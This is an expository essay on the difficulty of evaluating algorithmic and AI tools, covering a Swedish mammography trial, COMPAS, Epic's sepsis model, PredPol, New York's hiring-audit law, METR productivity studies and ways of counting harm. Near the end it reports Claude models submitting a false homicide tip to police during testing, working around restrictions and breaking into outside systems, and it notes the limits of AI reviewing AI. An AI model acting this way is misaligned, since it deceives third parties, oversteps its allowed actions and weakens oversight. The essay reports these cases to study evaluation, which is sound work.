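The MASAI trial in Sweden, which tested AI in breast cancer screening, was large enough to answer its main question. Two radiologists normally read each mammogram. In the AI group, the software Transpara scored each mammogram from 1 to 10. Those that scored 10 went to two radiologists, and the rest went to one. The software also marked suspicious areas on higher-scoring mammograms.

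*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reports on a trial that randomised 105,934 women. Radiologists found 338 cancers in the AI group and 262 in the other group, a ratio of 1.29 with a confidence interval from 1.09 to 1.51. They did 44% fewer readings in the AI group, and the rate of false alarms was nearly the same in both groups.

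Finding more cancers isn't necessarily a benefit, because some would never have caused harm. The study's main outcome was therefore interval cancers, which are missed by screening and diagnosed before the next screening or within two years. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group and 1.76 in the other group, a ratio of 0.88 with a confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18.

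That interval includes 1, so the trial did not show that AI reduces interval cancers. Detecting a 12% fall from such a low rate would take about 600,000 women per group. The researchers instead asked an easier question, whether AI-supported screening was "non-inferior", meaning not worse by more than a margin fixed in advance. They set the margin at a 20% increase, and the upper end of the interval was an 18% increase, so the AI met the test. Since it also saved radiologists a lot of work, a health service could reasonably adopt it on this evidence.

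The trial only just met its margin. There were so few interval cancers that, if the two groups had had identical rates, the confidence interval would have reached about 1.35, well beyond the margin. The trial succeeded partly because the AI group did somewhat better, whether through a real benefit or luck. The result is still inconclusive for anyone who would accept an increase of no more than 10%, and ruling out a larger increase would require a trial with about four times as many women.

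Several features of the trial made even this answer possible:

- The hospitals' imaging system randomised women automatically, and only 172 of 106,106 declined to take part.
- It randomised individual women, so there was no large design effect from clustering.
- The AI score determined how many radiologists read each mammogram, so staff could not simply ignore it. More than 99% of women in the AI group received the screening they were assigned.
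- A missed cancer usually causes symptoms eventually, and a cancer registry records the diagnosis. A bail court never gets this information about the people it jails.

Screening began in April 2021, and the researchers had to wait two years after the last woman's visit to count interval cancers. They published the main result in January 2026, when the version of the software they had tested was almost five years old.

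## What vendors and agencies withhold from evaluators

In the Swedish mammography trial, researchers could compare the software's score with the radiologists' decision and any later cancer diagnosis. Outside evaluators of commercial tools rarely get records this complete. The vendor may treat scores as confidential, the agency may refuse to release them, and sometimes nobody saved them.

### The records an evaluator needs

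These records support different estimates, so an evaluator who has five of them may still be stuck without the sixth.

| Record | What an evaluator cannot estimate without it |
|---|---|
| Scores exactly as staff saw them | How accurate the tool was in use |
| Dates and details of each software version | The effect of any one version |
| Thresholds, and rules that turn scores into recommendations | The effect of an alert or label, by comparing cases just above and just below the line |
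| Who saw each score, and when | The effect of reading a score, as opposed to having access to it |
| Decisions, including overrides | How much the tool changed what staff did |
| Outcomes for people with and without the tool | Whether the tool helped or harmed anyone |

Recalculating old scores is a poor substitute for saving them. Suppose a hospital sends an alert at a score of 6, and a patient's score at 10:00 is 4. The result of a 9:30 blood test arrives at 11:00, but the database files it under 9:30. An evaluator who recalculates the 10:00 score from the database includes that result, gets 8, and credits the tool with an early warning that no doctor received.

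Logging who looked at each score takes little effort. The Swiss employment researchers had such a log, and it showed how seldom caseworkers opened the predictions. Without it, they would have known only that access to the predictions changed nothing.

### A public formula and a secret one

The table omits the formula because evaluators can often do without it. The PSA's factors are public, and anyone who knows a defendant's age and criminal history can work out the scores by hand. But the formula doesn't show how a judge will react to a score or whether defendants will behave differently as a result, so researchers still needed trials in Wisconsin and Utah to study the PSA's effects.

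COMPAS, a risk tool from Northpointe (now Equivant), is the best-known example of a secret formula. In 2013 a Wisconsin judge referred to Eric Loomis's COMPAS scores when sentencing him to six years in prison. Loomis argued that he could not challenge the scores because Northpointe would not reveal how COMPAS weighed its inputs. The Wisconsin Supreme Court ruled against him in *State v. Loomis* (2016). It reasoned that he could check the inputs, which came from public records and his own answers, and that judges may consider a score if it does not determine the sentence. It also required a written warning to judges that the company treats its method as a trade secret.

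Because the COMPAS formula was secret, Loomis had no way to show that it had treated him wrongly. Secrecy did much less to stop outsiders from testing the tool's accuracy. In 2016 journalists at ProPublica used a public-records request to get COMPAS scores for thousands of people arrested in Broward County, Florida, and matched them with later arrests. Among people not rearrested within two years, COMPAS had rated about 45% of Black defendants as medium or high risk, compared with about 24% of white defendants. Northpointe replied that a given score meant roughly the same chance of rearrest for both groups. Both claims can be true when the groups have different rearrest rates, so the dispute was mainly about what counts as fair.

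An evaluator could not tell from scores and arrest records whether COMPAS had changed anyone's sentence. To estimate its effect, the evaluator would need sentences from similar cases in which the judge had no score.

### Epic's sepsis model in Michigan

A hospital can test a vendor's secret model on its own patients. In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) tested the first version of Epic's sepsis model, which hundreds of hospitals were already using. Their data covered 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospital between December 2018 and October 2019. Patients developed sepsis in 2,552 of those stays, or 7%. The model's AUC was 0.63, while Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83.

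The model flagged 6,971 stays, or 18% of the total, when alerts were set at a score of 6 or more. Only 843 of those stays involved sepsis, and the model missed the other 1,709 stays with sepsis, or 67% of all sepsis cases. Doctors had already given prompt antibiotics to most of the septic patients it flagged. It identified 183 who had not received them in time, or about one for every 38 stays with an alert.

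According to Jercich's *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, Epic objected that the researchers had chosen a low threshold and had not tuned the model as a hospital would before using it. Epic argued that a low threshold would suit a rapid-response team that wants to check many patients, while ward doctors and nurses would need a higher one. A higher threshold would produce fewer false alarms but would also miss more than 67% of cases. It would not change the AUC, which doesn't depend on the threshold.

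Epic also pointed out that the model would probably have identified 183 patients whom staff might otherwise have missed. That could help them if doctors noticed those 183 alerts among nearly 7,000 and acted on them. To find out whether doctors did, the hospital would need records of how they responded.

### Who counts as having sepsis

Much of the disagreement was about what the model was supposed to predict. Karandeep Singh, one of the Michigan researchers, explains in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that Epic had identified sepsis from hospital bills and dated its onset from when a clinician intervened. The Michigan team used criteria closer to those of Medicare and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and excluded scores from after clinicians had intervened. Singh accepts that Epic's analysis isn't wrong on its own definition,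 but objects that hospitals bill differently and that a model trained this way learns to predict sepsis that doctors have already recognised.

The two sets of results also came from different hospitals, so they don't show how much of the gap was due to the definition. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) isolated that effect in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* by applying three definitions to the same scores. They ran the second version of Epic's model silently during 198,494 visits to the Mass General Brigham hospitals in and around Boston.

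| Definition | Main use | Visits counted as sepsis | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| SEP-1 | Reporting hospital quality to the US government | 2,366 | 0.94 |
| Sepsis-3 | Clinical research | 5,832 | 0.89 |
| Adult Sepsis Event | Public health surveillance by the CDC | 3,881 | 0.85 |

A vendor could truthfully advertise 0.94 while a critic, using a different definition, truthfully reports 0.85. An evaluator with the scores and patient records can calculate both figures, but one who has only the vendor's summary has to accept the vendor's definition.

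### What Epic has changed

Epic released the second version in 2022. It uses a different kind of algorithm, learns from the Sepsis-3 definition and lets each hospital train it on local patients. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 227,091 patient visits at four American health systems. The second version's AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the first version at the same sites. It did almost as well on scores from before staff appeared to suspect sepsis, where the first version had a serious weakness.

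The 2021 result is therefore out of date for hospitals that have upgraded. But Epic told the researchers in August 2025 that more than 100 organisations still used the first version, while 95 used the second. An evaluator who knows only that a hospital uses "the Epic model" can't tell which results apply. Even for the first version, outside tests have produced AUCs from 0.47 to 0.83, according to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model’s ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports that this version did worse in hospitals with more sepsis and more cancer patients.

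Thresholds also differ between sites. To catch 60% of sepsis cases with the second version, Michigan's hospital would have to send alerts at a score of 14, while Emory Healthcare in Atlanta could wait until 37. At those thresholds, 13% to 26% of flagged patients at the four health systems had sepsis, so most alerts were still false alarms.

Epic said in 2021 that its customers had "complete transparency" into the model, but others do not. Dutta and colleagues note that Epic's customers can get the full details of how it developed the second version. Wong, Currey and colleagues cite a Microsoft Teams meeting with two Epic employees as their source for the company's own accuracy figures.

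Neither 2026 study measured whether the alerts saved lives. *Early clinical evaluation of a vendor developed pediatric artificial intelligence sepsis model* (2025), an independent test, did look at patients' outcomes. It compared visits to two children's emergency departments before and after they introduced an alert. The model predicted less accurately than the vendor had reported. After the alert was introduced, children with sepsis received fluids about 17 minutes sooner, with an interval from 1.5 to 32 minutes. They received antibiotics about 10 minutes sooner, but that interval barely includes zero.

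The share of children with sepsis who died within 30 days fell from 6.1% (45 of 741) to 4.7% (52 of 1,114). The interval for this 1.4-point drop runs from a drop of about 3.5 points to a rise of 0.7, so the result is inconclusive. The departments also recorded sepsis in a larger share of visits after the change. If the alert led doctors to diagnose more mild cases, the death rate among diagnosed children would fall even if the alert saved nobody. These deaths hardly changed per 100,000 visits of any kind, going from 16.8 to 15.7.

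### PredPol's favourable trial

When a vendor's own researchers run the evaluation, they can get data that outsiders can't, but they choose which analysis to emphasise. In *Randomized controlled field trials of predictive policing* (2015), Mohler, Short and colleagues tested the algorithm behind PredPol in three divisions of the Los Angeles Police Department. Before each of 510 test days, the algorithm and a human analyst separately marked 150-metre-wide squares as likely sites of burglary or vehicle crime. Officers received one of the two maps at random, without knowing its source.

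The algorithm predicted crime better than the analysts did. In one division, Mohler and colleagues checked each set of predictions on days when officers were using the other map. The algorithm's squares contained 4.7% of the crime and the analyst's contained 2.1%. They also reported that patrols using the algorithm reduced crime by 7.4%, while patrols using the analysts' maps had no significant effect.

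The evidence for the 7.4% reduction is much weaker. It comes from comparing days when officers spent more time in the marked squares with days when they spent less, and nobody randomised that time. Officers went to the squares when they were free, and a day with a lot of crime would have kept them busy elsewhere. Crime could therefore be lower on days with more patrol time even if the patrols deterred no one.

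Mohler and colleagues also did not test the algorithm's maps against the analysts' maps. They estimated that 1,000 minutes of patrol prevented about 1.0 crimes with the algorithm's maps and 0.5 with the analysts'. The published standard errors imply that the difference could be anything from 1.8 fewer crimes with the algorithm to 0.8 more. A simpler comparison is between the days randomly assigned to each map. The counts imply about 1% less crime on days with the algorithm's map, with an interval of very roughly 7% less to 5% more. The trial is good evidence about prediction, but both intervals include zero, so it does not show whether using the algorithm's maps reduced crime more than using the analysts'.

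Two of the seven authors had co-founded PredPol and three were on its advisory board, as the paper discloses. The other two worked for police forces that took part in the research. These ties are a good reason to let independent researchers reanalyse the daily crime counts and patrol times, though they don't make the findings wrong.

In 2023 journalists at The Markup checked 23,631 of the company's 2018 predictions for Plainfield, New Jersey. Fewer than 100 matched a reported crime of the predicted type, a success rate below 0.5%. Police had not patrolled these places in response to the predictions, so their presence had not prevented the predicted crimes.

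That is a poor use of an officer's time, but the figure is hard to judge without a baseline. In the Los Angeles division described above, 46 crimes occurred in the roughly 4,680 squares that the algorithm marked on days when officers did not have its map, a rate of about 1%. The analyst's rate was about 0.4%, close to Plainfield's. Each Los Angeles square also covered three types of crime, while each Plainfield prediction covered one. The Plainfield check shows that individual forecasts almost never came true, but it can't show whether Plainfield's own officers would have chosen better places.

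### New York's audit law

New York City's Local Law 144, which the city began enforcing in July 2023, requires employers that use certain hiring algorithms to commission an independent audit every year and post a summary online. The auditor calculates an impact ratio, which is one group's selection rate divided by that of the most-selected group. If a tool selects 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, the ratio for women is 0.8. American regulators often treat a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination, but Local Law 144 sets no minimum.

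Employers decide for themselves whether the law applies. The law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Two employers with identical software can therefore have different duties if one says its recruiters give more weight to interviews.

For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 students searched the websites of 391 employers and found 18 audit reports and 13 of the required notices to applicants. The researchers could not tell how many of the other employers had broken the law, because an employer with no report might not use a hiring algorithm, might consider its tool exempt, or might have commissioned an audit and withheld the results. Nearly all the published ratios were above 0.8, which could mean that the tools treat groups similarly or that employers with worse results did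 not publish them.

For *Auditing the Audits* (2025), Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues spent hundreds of hours collecting 116 audits. They found audits for only about 2% of Fortune 500 companies. Some employers and auditors had replaced old audits with new ones, removing the record a researcher would need to tell whether a tool had improved. Many audits also left out applicants whose sex or race was unknown. If, in the example above, another 20 women had applied without stating their sex and the tool had selected four of them, the audit would still report a ratio of 0.8, but the true ratio would be 0.73.

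The city has done little to fill these gaps. In December 2025, New York's State Comptroller published an audit of the city's enforcement of its AI hiring law over the law's first two years. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), 75% of the auditors' test calls about hiring tools never reached the responsible department. That department had reviewed 32 companies and found one problem, while the auditors found at least 17 potential problems at the same companies. All 32 had already published audits, so the department's review could not have revealed anything about employers that had published none.

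Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* reports that the department fully accepted 10 of the 13 recommendations. The department said there was no evidence of widespread violations, but it declined to study why it received so few complaints or to set up a process for finding violations that no one has complained about. Enforcement may now become stricter. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) describes a new commissioner with a larger budget, a research division and an interest in algorithmic decisions. A state audit covered by City & State (2026) found that the city also depends on self-reporting for its own tools.

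Even with full compliance, the audits would not establish whether a tool improves on the recruiters it assists or replaces. They do not compare the two, and no law makes employers publish the recruiters' own impact ratios. A tool with a ratio of 0.75 would be an improvement if the recruiters' ratio had been 0.6.

### Reasons for secrecy and ways around them

Vendors and agencies have some good reasons to withhold information. A competitor that obtained a model's formula could copy it without paying for the research. People could game a tool they understood, for example by filling a CV with words that the software scores highly. The data describe patients, defendants and children who never agreed to let strangers read their records.

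The trade-secret argument mostly protects the formula, which the Michigan researchers did not need to test Epic's model. When a case depends on the formula, as Loomis's did, a judge can issue a protective order that lets the defendant's expert inspect it but not disclose it. This can give one defendant a fair hearing, but if the findings also stay confidential, the next defendant has to repeat the whole process.

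How easily people could game a tool depends partly on whether they can change its inputs. Defendants can't change their age or past convictions, so they gain little from knowing the PSA's factors. A burglar could use tomorrow's patrol map, but a police department can safely release the map from five years ago. Gaming is a more serious concern for hiring software because applicants write their own CVs, but an evaluator could still study the scores under a confidentiality agreement.

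Privacy is hard to protect because evaluators need records about individuals, and removing names may not hide someone with an unusual history. One solution is a secure data room, where researchers analyse the records on a controlled computer system and take away only summary results. The four health systems in the 2026 Epic study went further and shared no patient data with one another. Each ran the analysis on its own patients, and the researchers combined the results. This method works well for measuring accuracy, but it can miss a death when a patient leaves one hospital and dies in another.

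These arrangements are useless if nobody kept the data or the agency has no right to share them. An agency has the most bargaining power before it buys a tool, when it can insist on a contract that requires the vendor to save every score with the time and the tool's version number, give notice of updates, and let independent researchers publish without the vendor's approval. A small county may struggle to win those terms from a large vendor, but several counties buying together would have a better chance.

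Organisations may also avoid evaluation because they fear the results. *Null Compliance* calculates a maximum fine of $547,500 a year under New York's law and notes that a discrimination case can cost much more. An employer that expects a bad result may therefore prefer to risk the fine. Lawmakers could encourage audits by limiting their use as evidence in court, but people whom a tool had unfairly rejected would then find it harder to prove their case.

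## Why few people remain unexposed to general-purpose AI

Someone evaluating a bail or sepsis tool can look for courts or hospitals that don't use it, even when the vendor withholds the tool's scores. People who go without frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models at a given time) are much harder to find.

The PSA informs one decision about a known defendant, and the court records whether that person returns to court. People use a frontier model for many different tasks, so an evaluator has no single decision to study. A programmer might use it to fix code, a student to write an essay, and a fraudster to draft emails. The users also change from week to week because almost anyone can open an account. The evaluator must then choose which outcomes to count, and the same model's release could look beneficial when measured by programmers' output and harmful when measured by fraud.

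The PSA also spread county by county, which left other counties for comparison. AI companies often release a new model to most of the world at once, and more than a billion people now use AI. *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024) lists China, Eritrea, Iran, North Korea, Russia and Saudi Arabia among the countries without access to ChatGPT, but a comparison of Eritrea with France would mostly reflect differences in income, internet access and government. Within a country, people who avoid AI may be older, poorer or warier of technology, all of which can affect the outcomes an evaluator wants to measure.

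AI can also affect people who never use it. Suppose it doubles the number of convincing scam emails everyone receives, and users and non-users lose the same additional amount of money as a result. Comparing the two groups would then show no effect.

### Developers who would not work without AI

METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, ran into this problem between two experiments on software developers. In both, experienced developers listed tasks they planned to do on open-source projects. METR randomly decided whether they could use AI for each task, and the developers recorded how long it took. The experiments measured productivity, but a safety study that asks people to go without AI would face the same difficulties.

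| Experiment | Developers | Change in time taken when AI was allowed | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| February to June 2025 | 16 | 19% longer | 2% to 39% longer |
| From August 2025, returning developers | 10 | 18% shorter | 38% shorter to 9% longer |
| From August 2025, new developers | 47 | 4% shorter | 15% shorter to 9% longer |

The second experiment covered more than 800 tasks, and both of its results are inconclusive. METR also considers the data unreliable, mainly because more developers had become unwilling to work without AI. Some declined to take part. Of those who took part, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One developer avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would otherwise take 20.

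Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take 10 hours without AI. AI saves one hour on six of them and five hours on the other four, which cuts the total from 100 hours to 74, a saving of 26%. If the developer submits only the first six tasks, the measured saving will be 10%. Random assignment can't correct this, because the developer left out the other four before METR assigned any tasks.

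| Problem in the second experiment | Likely effect on the estimated time saving |
|---|---|
| Developers who expect most from AI decline to take part | Too small |
| Developers hold back tasks they expect AI to speed up most | Too small |
| METR cut pay from $150 to $50 an hour, so fewer people accept working without AI | Too small |
| Developers leave tasks unfinished when they can't use AI | Too small, if those tasks would have taken longest |
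| Developers work on something else while AI agents run, so they struggle to log their time | Too small if they count the waiting, too large if they leave out time spent supervising |
| The finished work differs in quality with and without AI | Either direction |

METR concludes that AI probably saved more time than estimated, although it notes that the selection seems to affect only a minority of developers and tasks. The conclusion is plausible, but it assumes that the developers who expect most from AI also gain most. In the first experiment, developers overestimated the time AI saved them by about 40 percentage points. Some may refuse to work without AI because it makes the work more pleasant.

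A reanalysis of the second experiment, *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026), gives METR's view some support. It estimated a 6% speed-up overall and 12% on tasks that developers had predicted AI would shorten substantially. The developers made those predictions before they knew whether they could use AI, so they may have had some ability to tell which tasks it would speed up.

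A safety study could miss the people most at risk if they refuse to take part. Suppose researchers pay volunteers to give up an AI companion for a month, to find out whether it makes people lonelier. The most attached users would probably be the most likely to refuse. If the companion also harms them most, even a perfectly randomised trial of everyone else would find little harm.

### What METR proposed and what it has published since

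METR suggested shorter, more intensive experiments, possibly with higher pay, to persuade more people to work without AI. It also proposed giving everyone the same task, which would stop developers from choosing what to submit. Another option was to randomise developers, so that each person uses AI for everything or nothing. This would reduce selection between tasks, but even more people might refuse to take part, and the experiment would have less statistical power. METR's other proposals were questionnaires, records of ordinary AI use and tests of what AI agents can do alone.

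Records and questionnaires don't require anyone to give up AI, but they rely on an estimate of how long the work would have taken without it. METR (2026) had an AI model estimate this for 5,305 transcripts of seven staff members working with a coding agent. The estimated time savings ranged from about 1.5-fold to 13-fold, which METR treats as a soft upper limit on the real gain. In a later METR survey, 349 technical workers reported a median threefold increase in speed, but only a 1.4-fold to twofold increase in the value of their work. METR's staff, who knew how far developers had previously overestimated their gains, reported the smallest increases in value.

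AI's effect on speed can differ from its effect on value because people choose different work once they have AI. METR's *Task Substitution and Uplift* (2026) gives the example of an engineer who writes four documents and four code changes in an eight-hour day, each taking an hour. AI halves the time for a code change, so the engineer now writes four documents and eight code changes. The old workload would take six hours with AI instead of eight, a 33% speedup. The new workload would have taken 12 hours without AI instead of eight, a 50% speedup. Under simplifying assumptions, the gain in value lies between 33% and 50%.

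The gap widens as AI gets faster. In METR's example, if a code change that used to take five hours now takes one, the corresponding gains are 67% and 200%. An experiment on a fixed list of tasks therefore can't fully measure the effect of access to AI, because people with AI take on work they would never have attempted without it, which could include harmful projects.

Evidence from inside AI companies is also incomplete. Anthropic reported that its staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, calculated from this that coding agents had more than doubled researchers' output. The calculation assumes that a line of code is worth as much as before, and some of his colleagues disagree with his conclusion. METR saw confidential evidence for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*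 (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of what METR had found most informative, saying it could help other AI developers.

METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) gives every participant AI, which avoids the problem of people refusing to work without it. In this pilot, METR randomly assigned participants to Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6 and gave them eight hours to make a piece of software run faster. The Fable 5 group needed about 4.4 hours to match what the Opus 4.6 group achieved in eight, so it worked about 1.8 times as fast.

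Comparing a newer model with an older one measures what the newer one adds, which is useful to a company deciding whether to release it. The comparison can't show what AI has done overall, and it could miss harm that builds up gradually. If each of five releases raises the rate of some harm by 5%, the total increase is 28%. By the usual sample-size formula, detecting one release's effect takes about 30 times as many cases as detecting the combined effect of all five.

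### Outages

Researchers can also use natural experiments, in which an outside event gives some people access and not others. For example, when an AI service fails, its regular users lose access for a few hours without choosing to.

Wu (2026), in *AIDA*, compiled a registry of 5,868 outages at 30 AI providers and compared them with activity on the Ethereum blockchain, where automated programs compete for trading profits. On the day of an eight-hour outage, the number of accounts releasing new trading code fell to about 67% of its usual level. It was about as low two days later and rebounded on the third day. Programs already in use kept trading as normal. This suggests that developers rely on AI to write the programs, but that the programs don't need it to run.

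The blockchain doesn't record which AI service a developer used or whether they switched to another during the outage. The rebound suggests the outage delayed some of the work rather than preventing it.

An AI outage doesn't show how people would behave if they had never used AI. Wu cites research on customer-support workers who had used an AI assistant for several months and kept their faster pace when it went down. Harms that build up slowly, such as dependence or loss of skill, also wouldn't disappear during a short outage, so a comparison of users before and during one could miss them.

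### Staggered release by country

In 2023 the petition site Change.org added a tool that drafts petitions with an OpenAI model. The United States, Britain and Canada got full access 11 weeks before Australia. *Introducing AI to an Online Petition Platform Changed Outputs but not Outcomes* (Corpus, Gilbert and colleagues, 2025) compared changes in the first three countries with changes in Australia.

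The tool increased the median petition's length from 110 words to about 164 and made petitions more alike. The share that received a comment within 30 days fell by an estimated 2.5 percentage points, with an interval from a fall of 6.4 to a rise of 1.3. The title's "not Outcomes" is a little too strong, since this interval rules out a large benefit but not a small benefit or a substantial harm.

Corpus and colleagues had to assume that people in all four countries used outside AI tools equally. Their use looked similar before the launch, but Australians could have turned to ChatGPT while others used the built-in tool. The study would then underestimate the effect of writing with AI, because it measures only what one more tool adds. Australia also held a national referendum during those 11 weeks, which could have changed how Australians used petitions. An analysis that added New Zealand and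 India to the comparison gave consistent results.

### Age limits

If a company bars anyone under 18 from its AI system, an evaluator can compare people just below and just above that age, much as researchers compared Wisconsin students on either side of a risk threshold. But in many countries an 18-year-old can also vote, buy alcohol or sign contracts, and any of these changes might affect the outcome.

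Teenagers can also lie about their age to get around a minimum age of 18. Suppose 60% of people just over 18 use the model, along with 50% of those just under. If using it raises the rate of some harm by 4 percentage points, the rate will differ between the two groups by only 0.4 points. Detecting that difference would take about 100 times as many people as a trial in which everyone in one group used the model and nobody in the other did.

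An age limit imposed on an existing service also takes something away from people who are used to it. *Disrupted Companionship* (2026) examines similar losses, although it isn't a study of age limits. It identified 30 events on 19 AI companion platforms between February 2023 and May 2026 in which a company disrupted users' existing relationships with their companions, and analysed how users responded. Distress after such an event could mean that the companion had been helping or that the user had become dependent on it. The response alone can't show whether the user would have been better off never having had the companion.

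### Italy's ban on ChatGPT

At the end of March 2023, Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT over privacy concerns. The ban lasted about four weeks, and researchers who studied it reached very different conclusions.

| Study | People compared | Period | Result in Italy |
|---|---|---|---|
| First version, 2023 | Over 8,000 professional developers in Italy and other European countries | Days around the ban | Output fell by about 50% for two business days, then recovered |
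| Revised version, 2024 | Over 36,000 developers in Italy, Austria, France and Spain | Four working days before and four after | No clear overall change |
| *Beyond Code*, 2025 | 88,022 developers in Italy, France and Portugal | Eight weeks before, four during and four after | Productivity fell by 6.4% |

The first two rows both come from Kreitmeir and Raschky. Their 2023 paper, *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, reported the sharp fall, and their 2024 revision replaced it. In the revision, about 23% of developers were active on a given day, and the ban changed that share by somewhere between a fall of 0.9 percentage points and a rise of 2.1. Less experienced developers seemed to produce more and better code without ChatGPT.

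*Beyond Code* (Bonabi, Bana and colleagues, 2025) argues that a few days are too short to capture the cycle of designing, writing and testing software. The criticism is fair, but a longer window gives other differences between countries more time to affect the result. WashU (2023) describes another study, which measured the same ban's effect on the stock-market value of Italian firms.

None of these comparisons could fully separate Italians who lost ChatGPT from those who got round the ban. Kreitmeir and Raschky found a sudden jump in searches for VPNs and in the use of Tor, both of which hide a user's location. GitHub Copilot, Claude and Bard also remained available. Bonabi and colleagues report checks suggesting that workarounds made little difference to their results. Even so, the comparisons measured the effect of losing easy access to one product in 2023, when fewer people had built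 their work around AI.

### Comparing more and less exposure

When everyone has access, researchers can still compare groups that AI affects to different degrees. *Generative AI Availability, Grades, and Student Satisfaction at a Large University* (2026) compares courses that differ in how easily students could hand their work to AI, before and after ChatGPT's release. But AI's abilities, students' use of it and teachers' grading policies all changed over the same period. In *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, Chen and Stratton (2026) use differences in when 718 firms adopted AI coding tools to estimate the tools' effects. They find that the tools made coding more productive, but that the gains didn't fully carry through to firms' output. However, firms chose when to adopt the tools, so early adopters may already have been changing in other ways.

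These studies can show whether AI has more effect where people use it more. They can't detect an effect that reaches heavy and light users equally, such as a rise in scam emails.

### Misuse that moves to another model

The workarounds in Italy point to a further problem for companies that try to measure their own safety work. When one model refuses to help someone, that person may get help from another model. Researchers call this displacement.

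Suppose 1,000 people a month use a company's model to write scam messages. The company adds a safeguard that stops 800 of them. If 600 of those get the same help elsewhere and 200 give up, the company records an 80% fall in misuse, but total misuse falls by only 20%. If all 800 get help elsewhere, total misuse doesn't change, but the company still records the same 80% fall.

The company's records show the 800 refusals but not what the refused users did next. Some people looked for a way round Italy's ban, but most of them presumably wanted help with ordinary work. A fraudster with money at stake might try harder, while someone acting on impulse might give up. Displacement can also make harm harder to see, because a person who moves to a model running on their own computer leaves no record with any AI company.

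A safeguard can still help when the people it blocks switch to another model, because that model may be less capable and finding it takes time. A safeguard that achieves little at one company could also achieve much more if every major developer adopted it, because people would have fewer alternatives. A study of one company's safeguard can't measure that larger effect, even if it counts every scam victim in the country.

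## Counting harm after an AI model is released

To measure whether a safeguard reduces scams or any other harm, someone has to count the harm. Courts can count missed hearings because they list every hearing and record who turns up. Nobody has such a list for the harm that general-purpose AI models do, so the counts come from incidents that somebody noticed, companies' searches of their own records, and tests by outsiders.

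### Incidents without a denominator

The AI Incident Database and similar collections list cases in which AI appears to have caused harm, drawing largely on news reports. One well-documented case proves that a kind of harm can happen, and it may show how. But the number of cases doesn't give the rate of harm, because nobody records how often people used the same models without harm.

Suppose a database lists 40 incidents one year and 80 the next. If people used AI three times as much in the second year, recorded incidents per use fell by a third. If journalists also became twice as likely to report each incident, the true rate fell by two-thirds.

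Comparing two databases can give a rough idea of how many incidents are missing from both. Suppose one lists 60 incidents, another lists 40, and 12 appear in both. The second database includes a fifth of the incidents in the first. If it also includes a fifth of all incidents, there were 200 in total, although the two lists contain only 88. The calculation assumes that the databases were compiled independently. If both rely on the same newspapers, they will overlap too much and the estimate will be too low.

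Some incidents never reach a newspaper because the people affected don't know AI was involved. On July 18, 2026, Anthropic was testing its model Claude Haiku 4.5 by having it invent and carry out tasks on randomly chosen web pages. One page, run by the Philadelphia police, asked for tips about an unsolved murder. The model filled in the form as if it were a witness who recalled seeing someone near the scene, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026). Its instructions prohibited logging in, buying things and entering personal data, but not submitting forms.

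The police did not know about the false tip until Anthropic told them on October 7, 81 days later, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). They then found it in the website's records, marked as spam and never forwarded. They said detecting and reporting the tip had taken two months and called the delay "unacceptable".

Anthropic published the case two days later in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), along with others in which Claude had exploited software flaws or worked around restrictions. It judged that the cases it had found so far had "minimal real-world impact". That seems right for a tip that went to a spam folder, though a more convincing one might have wasted detectives' time. The police had the record all along but no reason to suspect a machine had written it. Such cases come to light only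 if the company looks for them, so a company that searches its records thoroughly could appear in more incident reports than a careless competitor.

### How thorough a search is

A company can miss incidents even when it searches for them. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes the company's search for cases in which Claude had broken into real outside systems during security tests. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts, which are records of what a model did, and found three incidents. In August it discovered that this search had left out some transcripts in which the model had internet access. They contained a fourth incident, from January.

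Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. A first scan for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, selected 9.2 million of them, or about 2%. Claude reviewed those and found the same four incidents and no others as severe.

This is decent evidence that Anthropic's records do not contain dozens of similar break-ins. But the search was tested on only four known incidents, and although it found all four, the 95% interval for the share of such incidents it would catch extends down to about 40%. The test was also easier than it looks if the search's designers had those four cases in mind. And because Claude was reviewing Claude, the reviewer could have missed the same warning signs that the reviewed model ignored.

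### What a classifier counts

Companies also scan users' conversations for harm. There are too many for people to read, so companies use a classifier, a program that flags conversations that seem to involve a particular kind of harm. The number of flags depends on both how often the harm occurs and how often the classifier is wrong. When the harm is rare, most of the flags can easily be mistakes.

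Suppose users have 1 million chats, of which 100 are harmful. A classifier catches 90% of those and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest.

| What changes | Harmful chats flagged | Harmless chats flagged | Total flags | Change in flags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 90 | 1,000 | 1,090 | |
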